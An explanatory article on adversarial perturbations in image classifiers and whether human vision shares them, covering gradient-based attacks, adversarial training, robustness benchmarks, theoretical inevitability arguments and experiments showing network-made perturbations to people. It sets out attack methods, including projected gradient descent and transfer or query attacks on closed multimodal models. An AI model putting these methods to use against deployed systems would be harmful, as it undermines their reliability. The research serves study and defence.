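# Sensitivity to small perturbations in biological and artificial neural networks

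## What adversarial perturbations are, and what it would mean for a brain to have them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by search, that alters a system's response as much as possible. The term comes from research on artificial neural networks that classify images. For almost any photograph, a short computer search with full knowledge of an ordinary network finds a change that people hardly notice but that switches the network's answer. The network might label a photograph of a panda "gibbon", for example, while a person still sees a panda. Brains also recognise objects with networks of neurons that learn from experience, which raises the question of whether they have similar weak points.

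People and other primates recognize objects mainly with the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas running from the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose neurons respond to complex shapes and objects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) counts some trained artificial networks as the leading scientific models of this chain, while *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) calls them promising but not yet adequate. Adversarial perturbations matter to this dispute because if a change that people barely see makes a model answer wrongly but doesn't affect people's answers, the model fails to capture something about human vision.

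### How a search finds a perturbation

An image classifier is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in this research, has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Every layer of the network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per category. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the category with the largest number is the network's answer. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 categories.

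Training relies on a loss, a single number that is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The training program uses calculus to find the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. For image after image, it then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

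An attack applies the same calculus to the pixels. It holds the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss goes up. Write x for the image, y for its correct category, f for the network, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, looks for

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the pixel budget, the largest perturbation the search may use, and δ* is the change within that budget that does the most damage to the correct answer. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, so attackers approach it in steps. Projected gradient descent, the method that Gaziv and colleagues used, repeats one update:

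δₖ₊₁ = Proj(δₖ + η · ∇L(f(x + δₖ), y))

The gradient ∇L now contains 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value, and each gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The program moves the perturbation a short distance, η, in the direction of the gradient. If the result exceeds the budget, the projection Proj replaces it with the nearest perturbation that fits. When size is measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. When it is measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value, the projection reduces every change larger than ε to ε. Gaziv and colleagues took 200 steps of size 0.02 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and 2,000 steps of size 2 for a budget of 50. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong answer, the program replaces y with the chosen category and lowers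 the loss instead of raising it.

All of this requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the weights. An attack that uses full knowledge of the system is called a white-box attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, note that images altered to fool one model often fool another, so an attacker who cannot see inside a model can attack it with images made to fool a different one. This is called a transfer attack, and it is currently the only kind that anyone can carry out on a brain.

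Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Wichmann and Geirhos summarise the finding: a tiny perturbation can make a network misclassify an image of any category as any other. They demonstrate it with a photograph of bananas and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Three different perturbations, none of which changes any pixel value by more than 1% of its range, change the network's answer to baseball, power drill and African crocodile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same weakness in simpler methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, which makes it harder to assume that a brain lacks it just because it is built differently.

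### Adversarial training, and where networks stand in 2026

The most effective defence so far is adversarial training. The network learns from photographs that an attack has just altered. With θ for the weights, and i running over the training images, the aim is

min over θ of Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack described above, run on each image against the current version of the network. The outer minimum is ordinary training. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained without such a defence is called standard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the method takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. The method can also go wrong. When Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, some networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack had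 used the correct label to construct each perturbation, and the networks had learned to exploit the resulting regularities.

Researchers now test the robustness of networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On ImageNet, the usual limit on the perturbation is ℓ∞ 4/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 4 levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. It classifies 83.9% of clean test images correctly and 71.0% under attack, so the attacks still make it misclassify about 15% of the images it had classified correctly. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher 71.54% under AutoAttack.

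Most of the robust networks readily available to researchers are weaker. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with an average accuracy of 46.69% under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255. The best reaches 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images, compared with 91.00% on clean images for the best standard network. When Bunzel compares networks of matching architecture, the robust ones are about 8.5 points less accurate on clean images on average. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, which partly explains why its networks fall short of the records. But the four classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared with human observers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* fall in the same range, from 42.2% to 62.3%.

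Networks remain vulnerable even when the images are small and the categories are few. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 after training on 500 million samples. The best network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% under attacks of the same size. Both networks classify over 93% of the clean images correctly.

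The evidence for multimodal models, which handle images and text together, is thinner but points to the same weakness. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes another defence, which gives 68.93% accuracy on a set of pet photographs at ℓ∞ 4/255. These are research models. The companies behind GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on either model. They have to use attacks developed on other models, or find attacks by trial and error using the model's answers.

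The evidence is better on how consistently the newest systems answer when a question changes in ordinary ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy questions, whose variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The top five of 18 models get 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row averages only 85.8%. Across all 18 models, errors in reading images account for 73% of wrong answers. Failure on one question only weakly predicts failure on the others in its family. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models fail the same variant, while the models mostly get the other three right.

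This loosely resembles adversarial sensitivity, in that models have isolated failures on questions very similar to ones they get right. But people wrote the variants without using a search to optimise them, and the changes are easy to see and sometimes alter the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it at least once, so the set over-represents variants that models find difficult. People make mistakes too, and a single person solved 90.8% of the original questions. The exam shows that the best multimodal models of late 2026 are still uneven on easy pictures, but it cannot measure how small a change would be enough to mislead them.

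### One scale for the size of a change

Experiments on networks, people and monkeys use different norms to limit the size of perturbations. The table below compares common sizes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average that counts large changes more heavily.

| Change | ℓ2 norm | Average change per value, in levels out of 255 |
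|---|---|---|
| An ℓ2 norm of 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.73 | 1.1 (all of it in one pixel) |
| Every value changed by 0.01, the limit in the banana example | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Every value changed by 4/255, the usual ImageNet test | 6.1 | 4 |
| An ℓ2 norm of 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Every value changed by 32/255 | 48.7 | 32 |
| Distance between two typical ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85 |
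| Distance from an all-black to an all-white image | 388 | 255 |

The norm of 30 comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who estimated that random changes up to this size leave human recognition intact. People can see a change of this size, but it is small in the sense that it is less than a quarter of the distance between two unrelated photographs. If a random change of norm 30 doesn't affect recognition but a change of the same norm found by search alters what people report, then the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

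But a norm doesn't show how a perturbation is distributed across an image. An ℓ2 norm of 30 may be a faint pattern of 20 levels across the whole picture or a solid patch of about 17 by 17 pixels turned from black to white. The same ℓ2 norm also corresponds to different changes per value at different image sizes. Spread evenly, a norm of 0.5, a standard budget on CIFAR-10, is 2.3 levels per value on that dataset's small images but a third of a level on a 224-by-224 image. This makes it easy to go wrong when comparing budgets across studies.

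### Three questions about brains

"Do brains share the weakness?" can mean several things, and evidence on one of them often gets used to answer another.

To test whether perturbations made for networks affect people, experimenters compute a perturbation on a network, show people the altered picture and record whether their choices shift. A clear shift means that the network and the brain respond to some of the same patterns. If the perturbation is small and the shift is large, it also means that people have adversarial perturbations. Finding no shift is much less informative, because the perturbation was computed to exploit the network's weak points, without any information about the brain's.

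Brains may have adversarial perturbations of their own. For a given person and photograph, some small change may flip what the person sees, whether or not it affects any existing network. No experiment can try every possible change to the photograph's 150,528 values, so the evidence has to come from mathematical argument and from perturbations computed on the most brain-like models available.

One question is whether a small change in neural activity spreads. An experimenter bypasses the eye, for example by making a neuron fire one extra time, and follows what happens in the cells around it. This question concerns how activity develops over time, and it is largely independent of the other two. A brain could amplify one extra impulse until the whole pattern of firing differed and still recognise the same object. A typical image classifier passes each image through once and has no ongoing activity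 in which a change could build up, yet tiny changes to the image flip its answer.

### What would count as an adversarial perturbation for a person

Wichmann and Geirhos apply machine learning's definition of an adversarial perturbation to people. Given an arbitrary image that people classify correctly, an adversarial perturbation is a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes them give a wrong category or, in the targeted case, one particular wrong category chosen in advance. The bound ε must be small, because a large ε allows trivial changes such as replacing a picture of bananas with one of a crocodile.

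They also describe the demonstration that would convince them. People would view the altered bananas at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, and would pick "crocodile" when forced to choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no such perturbation exists, and call this the crocodile conjecture. They concede that strictly speaking the answer is unknown, and say they would love to be proven wrong. They doubt that one exists mainly because people rely heavily on shape, which a tiny perturbation cannot change much.

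An adversarial perturbation takes a picture that people find easy and makes them get it wrong. Hard images don't meet this definition, because people make mistakes on many unaltered photographs, and those mistakes come from the photograph itself. Ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit and known visual illusions don't meet it either. They depend on particular arrangements of shapes, whereas a search can find an adversarial perturbation of a standard network for an arbitrary picture. Wiyatno and colleagues instead treat illusions as a human counterpart of adversarial examples, made by hand rather than by algorithm, and suggest that both work by pushing the input away from what natural scenes look like. They may be right about the mechanism, but the stricter definition is more useful for measurement because it fixes a starting image, a limit on the size of the change, and a wrong answer that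 one can count.

Taken literally, however, the crocodile test separates people from standard networks but not from the best robust ones. The network of Wang and colleagues keeps about 85% of its correct answers under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which is larger than 0.01, even when any wrong answer counts as a success. So for most pictures, the known attacks could not make it classify a banana as a crocodile either. It still has adversarial perturbations, since the attacks change about 15% of its correct answers. The useful comparison between a robust network and a person is therefore one of degree: how large the budget must be, for what share of images, and how freely the attacker can choose the wrong answer.

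### Why measurements on a brain give a lower bound

Researchers can't run the update rule above on a brain because they can't read out how a person's answer would change with each pixel value. Trial and error is a poor substitute. Attacks that use only a network's answers may need thousands of answers to nearly identical pictures, and Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human answers are noisy and depend on what the person saw before.

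The remaining option is to attack a model. Researchers take a network that resembles the ventral stream, compute a perturbation on it, and show the altered picture to a person or an animal. Let V(ε) be the largest effect that any perturbation within budget ε could have on that brain. The effect of the model's perturbation may equal V(ε) if the model is very good, but it will usually be smaller and cannot be larger. Gaziv and colleagues therefore call their estimates lower bounds, since the models they used to probe human vision are imperfect. A better model can only raise the bound. When a perturbation has no effect, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the brain has no weak point within that budget or the model failed to find it.

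The bound holds only for effects that the perturbation causes. People also press the wrong button or lose attention, which adds errors on any picture. Gaziv and colleagues therefore used pictures of plain circles and triangles to measure how often each participant answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

The history of defences for networks is a reason to take the bound seriously. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that a stronger attack broke defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year, and that a group of defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 was broken shortly after acceptance. The 2018 defences relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient hard to compute without removing the network's weak points. Even minor details of the attack matter. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are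 significantly stronger than the same attacks with 16-bit numbers. A brain's gradient is completely hidden, so the brain would look stable under a weak attack whether or not it was.

One partial remedy is to test networks, like people, on perturbations computed without access to them. Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations on one network, then tested them on people and on a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. This is much fairer than comparing people's answers with the results of a white-box attack, but some bias remains. The second network is much more like the first than a brain is, so the perturbations will tend to work better on it than on people. If people are less affected, their visual systems may be more stable, or the first network may only be a worse model of them than of the second network.

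## Mathematical arguments that any recogniser, including a brain, must have such weak points

Nobody can compute a brain's gradient, so experiments give only a lower bound on its sensitivity. A mathematical argument doesn't require the gradient. If adversarial perturbations follow from the number of inputs, the error rate or the distribution of images, then brains have them too, even if no experiment has found one. Researchers have proposed arguments of all three kinds, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a brain.

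### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With weights w, adding a perturbation δ to the image x changes the sum from w·x to w·x + w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the most effective perturbation raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by

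ε · m · n

The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation stays at ε as the number of inputs, n, increases, but its effect grows in proportion to n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights have similar magnitudes, around m, changes with random signs typically shift the sum by about ε · m · √n. For 150,528 inputs, the aligned perturbation therefore shifts the sum about 388 times as far.

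Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a single weighted sum, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 (the ℓ∞ budget). Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that popular designs behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. One step along the sign of the gradient, the best possible attack on a linear model, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at the same budget. Training on random noise of that size barely helped, while adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%.

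Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space but bend at the borders between them, so the assumption of linearity holds only within a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many borders, significantly more than a path in a random direction does. Small effects can still add up across the bends if the slope keeps roughly the same direction, but the simple formula no longer gives the total.

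The argument also has a gap that matters more for brains. A large number of inputs creates a weak point only when the weights pick out a pattern that is faint in natural images. For example, a cell that averages the brightness of a picture gives each of its n inputs a weight of 1/n. Raising every input by 4/255 raises the cell's output by 4/255, however large n is, and natural pictures differ in brightness by far more than that.

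Cells in the brain add up many inputs, and Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that the linear operations in artificial networks were modelled on simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. But a brain need not be linear overall, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even a network with one hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists perturbation. Their argument shows that a linear recogniser is vulnerable if it relies on faint patterns, but not that a brain is such a recogniser.

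### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a theorem that holds however the recogniser works. Take a photograph and add an independent Gaussian random number, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Let μ be the fraction of these noisy images that the recogniser gets wrong. If μ is below one half, then

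median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The distance is measured in the ℓ2 norm. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The bound is small because the noise has a standard deviation of only σ in any one direction, even though its total length is about σ√n. If errors make up 1% of the noisy images, they are farthest from the rest when they occupy everything beyond a flat boundary, which then lies 2.33σ from the original photograph. If the error region has any other shape, the typical noisy image is at least as close to an error.

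Noise with a total norm of 30, spread over 150,528 values, has a σ of about 0.077. If the recogniser gets 1% of such images wrong, half of them lie within 0.18 of an error. That is the size of a change of one level out of 255 in about 2,100 of the values. The bound grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Share of noisy images that the recogniser gets wrong | Upper bound on the median ℓ2 distance to an error |
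|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 |
| One in a million | 0.37 |
| One in a billion | 0.46 |

The theorem concerns noisy images. For the clean photograph, the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error only if the boundary is flat, but Ford and colleagues found that it predicts the distances for several real networks quite well. In one example, they added noise with a norm of about 31 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the clean photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error at 0.024.

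The proof is hard to apply to people because it requires a fixed set of images that the recogniser gets wrong. If a participant always recognises the object but presses the wrong key on 1% of trials, the measured error rate is 1%, but no picture causes the errors. The set is therefore empty, and the bound gives no information about nearby pictures. Researchers could instead count a picture as an error only if the participant gets it wrong on more than half of repeated viewings, but they would then have to show the same noisy pictures many times without the participant learning to recognise them.

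Internal noise, meaning random fluctuation in the activity of neurons, can make a person respond differently to the same picture on different occasions, but it can also protect against small perturbations. If it acted like Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on the pixels, no perturbation with a norm below 2.33s could raise the chance of an error from 1% to 50%. Real neural noise arises after light has reached the eye, so it need not act like noise on the pixels, and the protection could be stronger for some patterns than for others.

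Still, the theorem implies that either people make practically no repeatable errors in noise of this strength, or perturbations far too faint to see can change their usual answer on many noisy pictures. If one in a million of these pictures reliably misled a person, half of the noisy pictures would lie within 0.37 of a misleading one, yet an experiment with 10,000 trials would probably not include any misleading ones. For the median distance to the nearest misleading picture to be as large as 1, the rate would have to be below about 10⁻³⁸. People are better than standard networks at recognising noisy images, but that alone doesn't show which possibility is correct.

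### Geometry in many dimensions

Other researchers have looked for weak points in the images themselves, using a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to any given equator. A patch covering 1% of the surface around a pole therefore reaches almost to the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to the patch.

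Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points. A search confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and n the number of dimensions. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10.

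A recogniser that makes no errors escapes this bound. One network that Gilmer and colleagues trained reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack. Real images, unlike spheres, vary much more in some directions than in others. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate did not make this degree of vulnerability inevitable.

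Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make an assumption about volume instead. Of all possible images with values from 0 to 1, suppose that one category fills a fraction larger than

½ exp(−πε²)

and that the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to it. Then some images in the category are either already misclassified or have an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, whatever the classifier. For ε = 30 the fraction is about 10⁻¹²²⁸, which seems an easy condition to meet. But in 150,528 dimensions, a box that spans 98% of the range of every pixel value has roughly this volume. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a category of photographs fills a vastly smaller fraction, and the theorem guarantees nothing at this budget.

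Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of images matters more than the number of dimensions. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the unavoidable ℓ2 perturbation and the norm of the image both grow by a factor of b. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of values, and found the photographs far easier to attack.

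Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe a different problem that can arise when images fill very little of the input space. Small steps in many directions then lead away from anything the classifier has learned from. Brains also learn from a small subset of possible images, so this could apply to them. But it shows only that learning may not determine the responses in those directions, and the responses could still be correct. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that certain networks have adversarial perturbations even without learning, when their weights are random. The proof depends on the networks' convolutional structure, in which the same weights apply at every position in the image, so it doesn't extend to brains as it stands.

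Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, explicitly include human vision in their argument. They suppose that a function turns d independent Gaussian numbers, which might describe pose, lighting and so on, into a natural image. The function is smooth, meaning that a step of length t in those numbers changes the image by at most L · t. Then for any classifier whose categories each cover at most half of the images, over 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier puts in another category. After rescaling, a typical image has a norm of about √d, so if d is large and L is not, a change of 2L is small relative to the image. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can change people's answers too, or no smooth function of this kind with many dimensions can generate natural images.

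The first alternative is less dramatic than it sounds. With d = 100, the bound for CIFAR-10 is that a change of at most 10% of an image's norm is enough to move a quarter of the images into another category. For a mid-grey picture, that is about 13 levels out of 255 per value, which is visible. Fawzi and colleagues accept that the bound does not contradict robust human vision at these sizes. The altered image in their proof is also a natural image, so a picture of a cat might become a picture of a dog, and a person who changed their answer would be right. The theorem shows that many images are close to a category boundary, but it does not show that any recogniser has put the boundary in the wrong place.

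Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that agree on nearly all images share some perturbations that change both their answers. If a person counts as one of the classifiers, some perturbations must change both the person's answer and a network's. But these shared perturbations may be as large as the bound allows, and an attack on the network alone could find quite different ones.

### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

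None of these results explains why standard networks are so much more fragile than the geometry requires. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this fragility to patterns that help to classify images but that small perturbations can disrupt. The paper defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average remains positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image.

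In one experiment, they constructed training images that kept only what a robust network used. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response in the robust network's last hidden layer as the original did. A new network trained on these images in the standard way was accurate on ordinary test images and fairly robust. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

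The other experiment kept the fragile features and made the visible ones useless. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network put it in another category, then relabelled it with that category. Every label looks wrong to a person. When the new labels were random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. When every image of a given category received the same wrong label, the visible shapes were consistently misleading, but the network still got 43.7% right. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network got 87.9% right with random labels and 64.4% with consistent wrong labels.

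This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain information about natural images, although not all do. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's perturbations, from which networks cannot learn to classify. They also note that visible features may explain a small part of the 63.3%.

A simple example shows why accurate classifiers rely on fragile features. Suppose the raw value of a coarse feature averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while that of a fine feature averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The most accurate weighted sum divides each average by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 400. This sum classifies images correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the coarse feature alone. A typical image in the first category scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering its fine feature by 0.02 reduces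 the score by 8, to −3, which reverses the answer.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features, as a noisy sense organ might, lowers the best weight for the fine feature from 400 to about 1, so the same change of 0.02 has almost no effect. Accuracy falls to about 84%, because the noise hides nearly all the information in the fine feature. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training does something similar in a model of this type, by treating the fragile feature as more uncertain than it is.

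People may therefore be less vulnerable than standard networks because their eyes and neurons are too noisy to use very faint patterns. If so, perturbations computed on a standard network should have little effect on people, while those computed on a robust network should have more, because they have to alter patterns that people can also use. People could still rely on fragile patterns that are strong enough to survive the noise, since learning and evolution also reward accuracy. It is a separate question whether the networks' fragile features are real properties of objects or, as Buckner suggests some may be, artefacts of deep learning.

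### How smooth the responses of visual cortex are

One measurement in animals is directly relevant to the theory. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded from about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice while the mice saw thousands of images. They divided the responses into principal components. The first is the pattern of joint activity that varies most from image to image, and each later one is the pattern that varies most among those remaining. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. This persisted after the researchers removed the usual correlations between pixels, so it didn't simply reflect the statistics of natural images.

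The rate of decay matters because later components tend to change faster as the image changes. Consider a stimulus with just one dimension, such as the angle of a bar, and think of the responses as a sum of waves. A wave that repeats k times over the full range of angles has a slope proportional to k. If its variance is λₖ, the average squared slope of the whole response is proportional to the sum of k²λₖ, which is finite only if λₖ falls faster than 1/k³. With d dimensions there are many more waves of each frequency, and the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The variance then has to fall faster than

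1/n^(1 + 2/d)

Stringer and colleagues proved that a code must meet this condition to be smooth, meaning that its responses change continuously and have a finite slope. Natural images vary in so many ways that 2/d is close to zero, so the exponent only has to be slightly above 1. The exponent also followed the limit when the experimenters used sets of images with different numbers of dimensions, according to an abstract for a talk on this research published by ENS, a university in Paris. The mouse code thus appears to be about as detailed as a smooth code can be.

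The theorem proves that smoothness implies fast decay, but not the converse. A much slower decay would have ruled out a smooth code, but the observed decay is only consistent with one, and its exponent is so close to the limit that it is hard to tell which side it falls on. A reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, finds that the later components decay faster than first estimated, which puts the code more safely on the smooth side. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent near 1 in macaque monkeys, but from only 166 neurons.

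It is also uncertain whether brains have this decay because it protects them from small perturbations. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal fashion*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) prove that a large population of neurons can encode a stimulus well even when its responses are not smooth and are highly sensitive to the input. They explain the decay as a compromise between saving energy and transmitting information. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach and trained artificial networks to have the same decay.

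If the code is smooth, a small enough change to the image produces only a small change in the response, but smoothness does not limit how steep the response can be. Standard image classifiers also compute continuous functions with finite slopes, yet tiny perturbations change their answers. The variances are also averages over many images, so the response could still be very steep around a few of them.

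Primary visual cortex is also only the first cortical stage of recognition. In the example with the coarse and fine features, the weak point came from a weight of 400 on a pattern with very little variance. Later visual areas could in principle also give large weights to faint components. With a 1/n decay, the components after the 1,000th make up about 24% of the variance in the first 10,000, so these areas have plenty of fine detail to use. The recordings from mice don't show how heavily the later areas weight this detail.

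## Perturbations made for standard networks, shown to people

Since 2018, several groups have shown people pictures made to fool networks, which tests the prediction that perturbations computed on a standard network have little effect on people. The pictures shift people's choices toward the networks' answers, but usually only a little. The main dispute is whether the shift reflects a sensitivity people share with networks or something simpler, such as a loss of image quality.

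### Brief glimpses of strongly perturbed photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reasoned that a perturbation that fools many different networks is more likely to fool a brain. They ran a targeted attack on the combined output of ten image classifiers and kept a picture only if it fooled all ten. They also blurred the networks' input increasingly towards the edges of the picture, much as human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, so that the attack could not rely on detail that people would miss.

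The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each perturbation pushed a picture towards the other category in its pair, with an ℓ∞ norm of 32 levels out of 255. People can see a change of this size, and it can exceed the random changes that Gaziv and colleagues estimated to be harmless.

Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross in the centre of a screen. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes under these conditions even on unaltered photographs, so a small additional effect is easier to measure. The short exposure also leaves little time for signals to travel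 back from later visual areas to earlier ones, feedback that the ten networks lack.

Any strong perturbation might make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues made an equally strong control with no target by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same norm and a similar texture, but it no longer lines up with the edges of the animal or vegetable. On two networks that weren't used to make the perturbations, the flipped version succeeded on at most 1.5% of pictures, compared with 57% to 89% for the upright version.

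People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with upright perturbations for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The two test networks did far worse than people, classifying 6% to 17% of the same pictures correctly.

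People might make more errors on a perturbed cat because the upright perturbation hides the cat's features more effectively than the flipped one does, and not because they see anything dog-like in it. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a test in which both answers were wrong. They perturbed a picture of an aeroplane, for example, towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, and participants had to answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding the aeroplane's features gives no reason to prefer either answer, yet participants chose the answer that the perturbation targeted significantly more than half the time in all three groups, most often with spiders and snakes. The bias was significant among fast responses but not among slow ones.

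This test is better evidence of a shared sensitivity than the error rates are. But a perturbation of 40 levels can add visible shapes and textures to a picture, and Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often strengthened or broke up edges. Someone who saw an aeroplane with a furry texture might reasonably answer "dog" without misperceiving anything.

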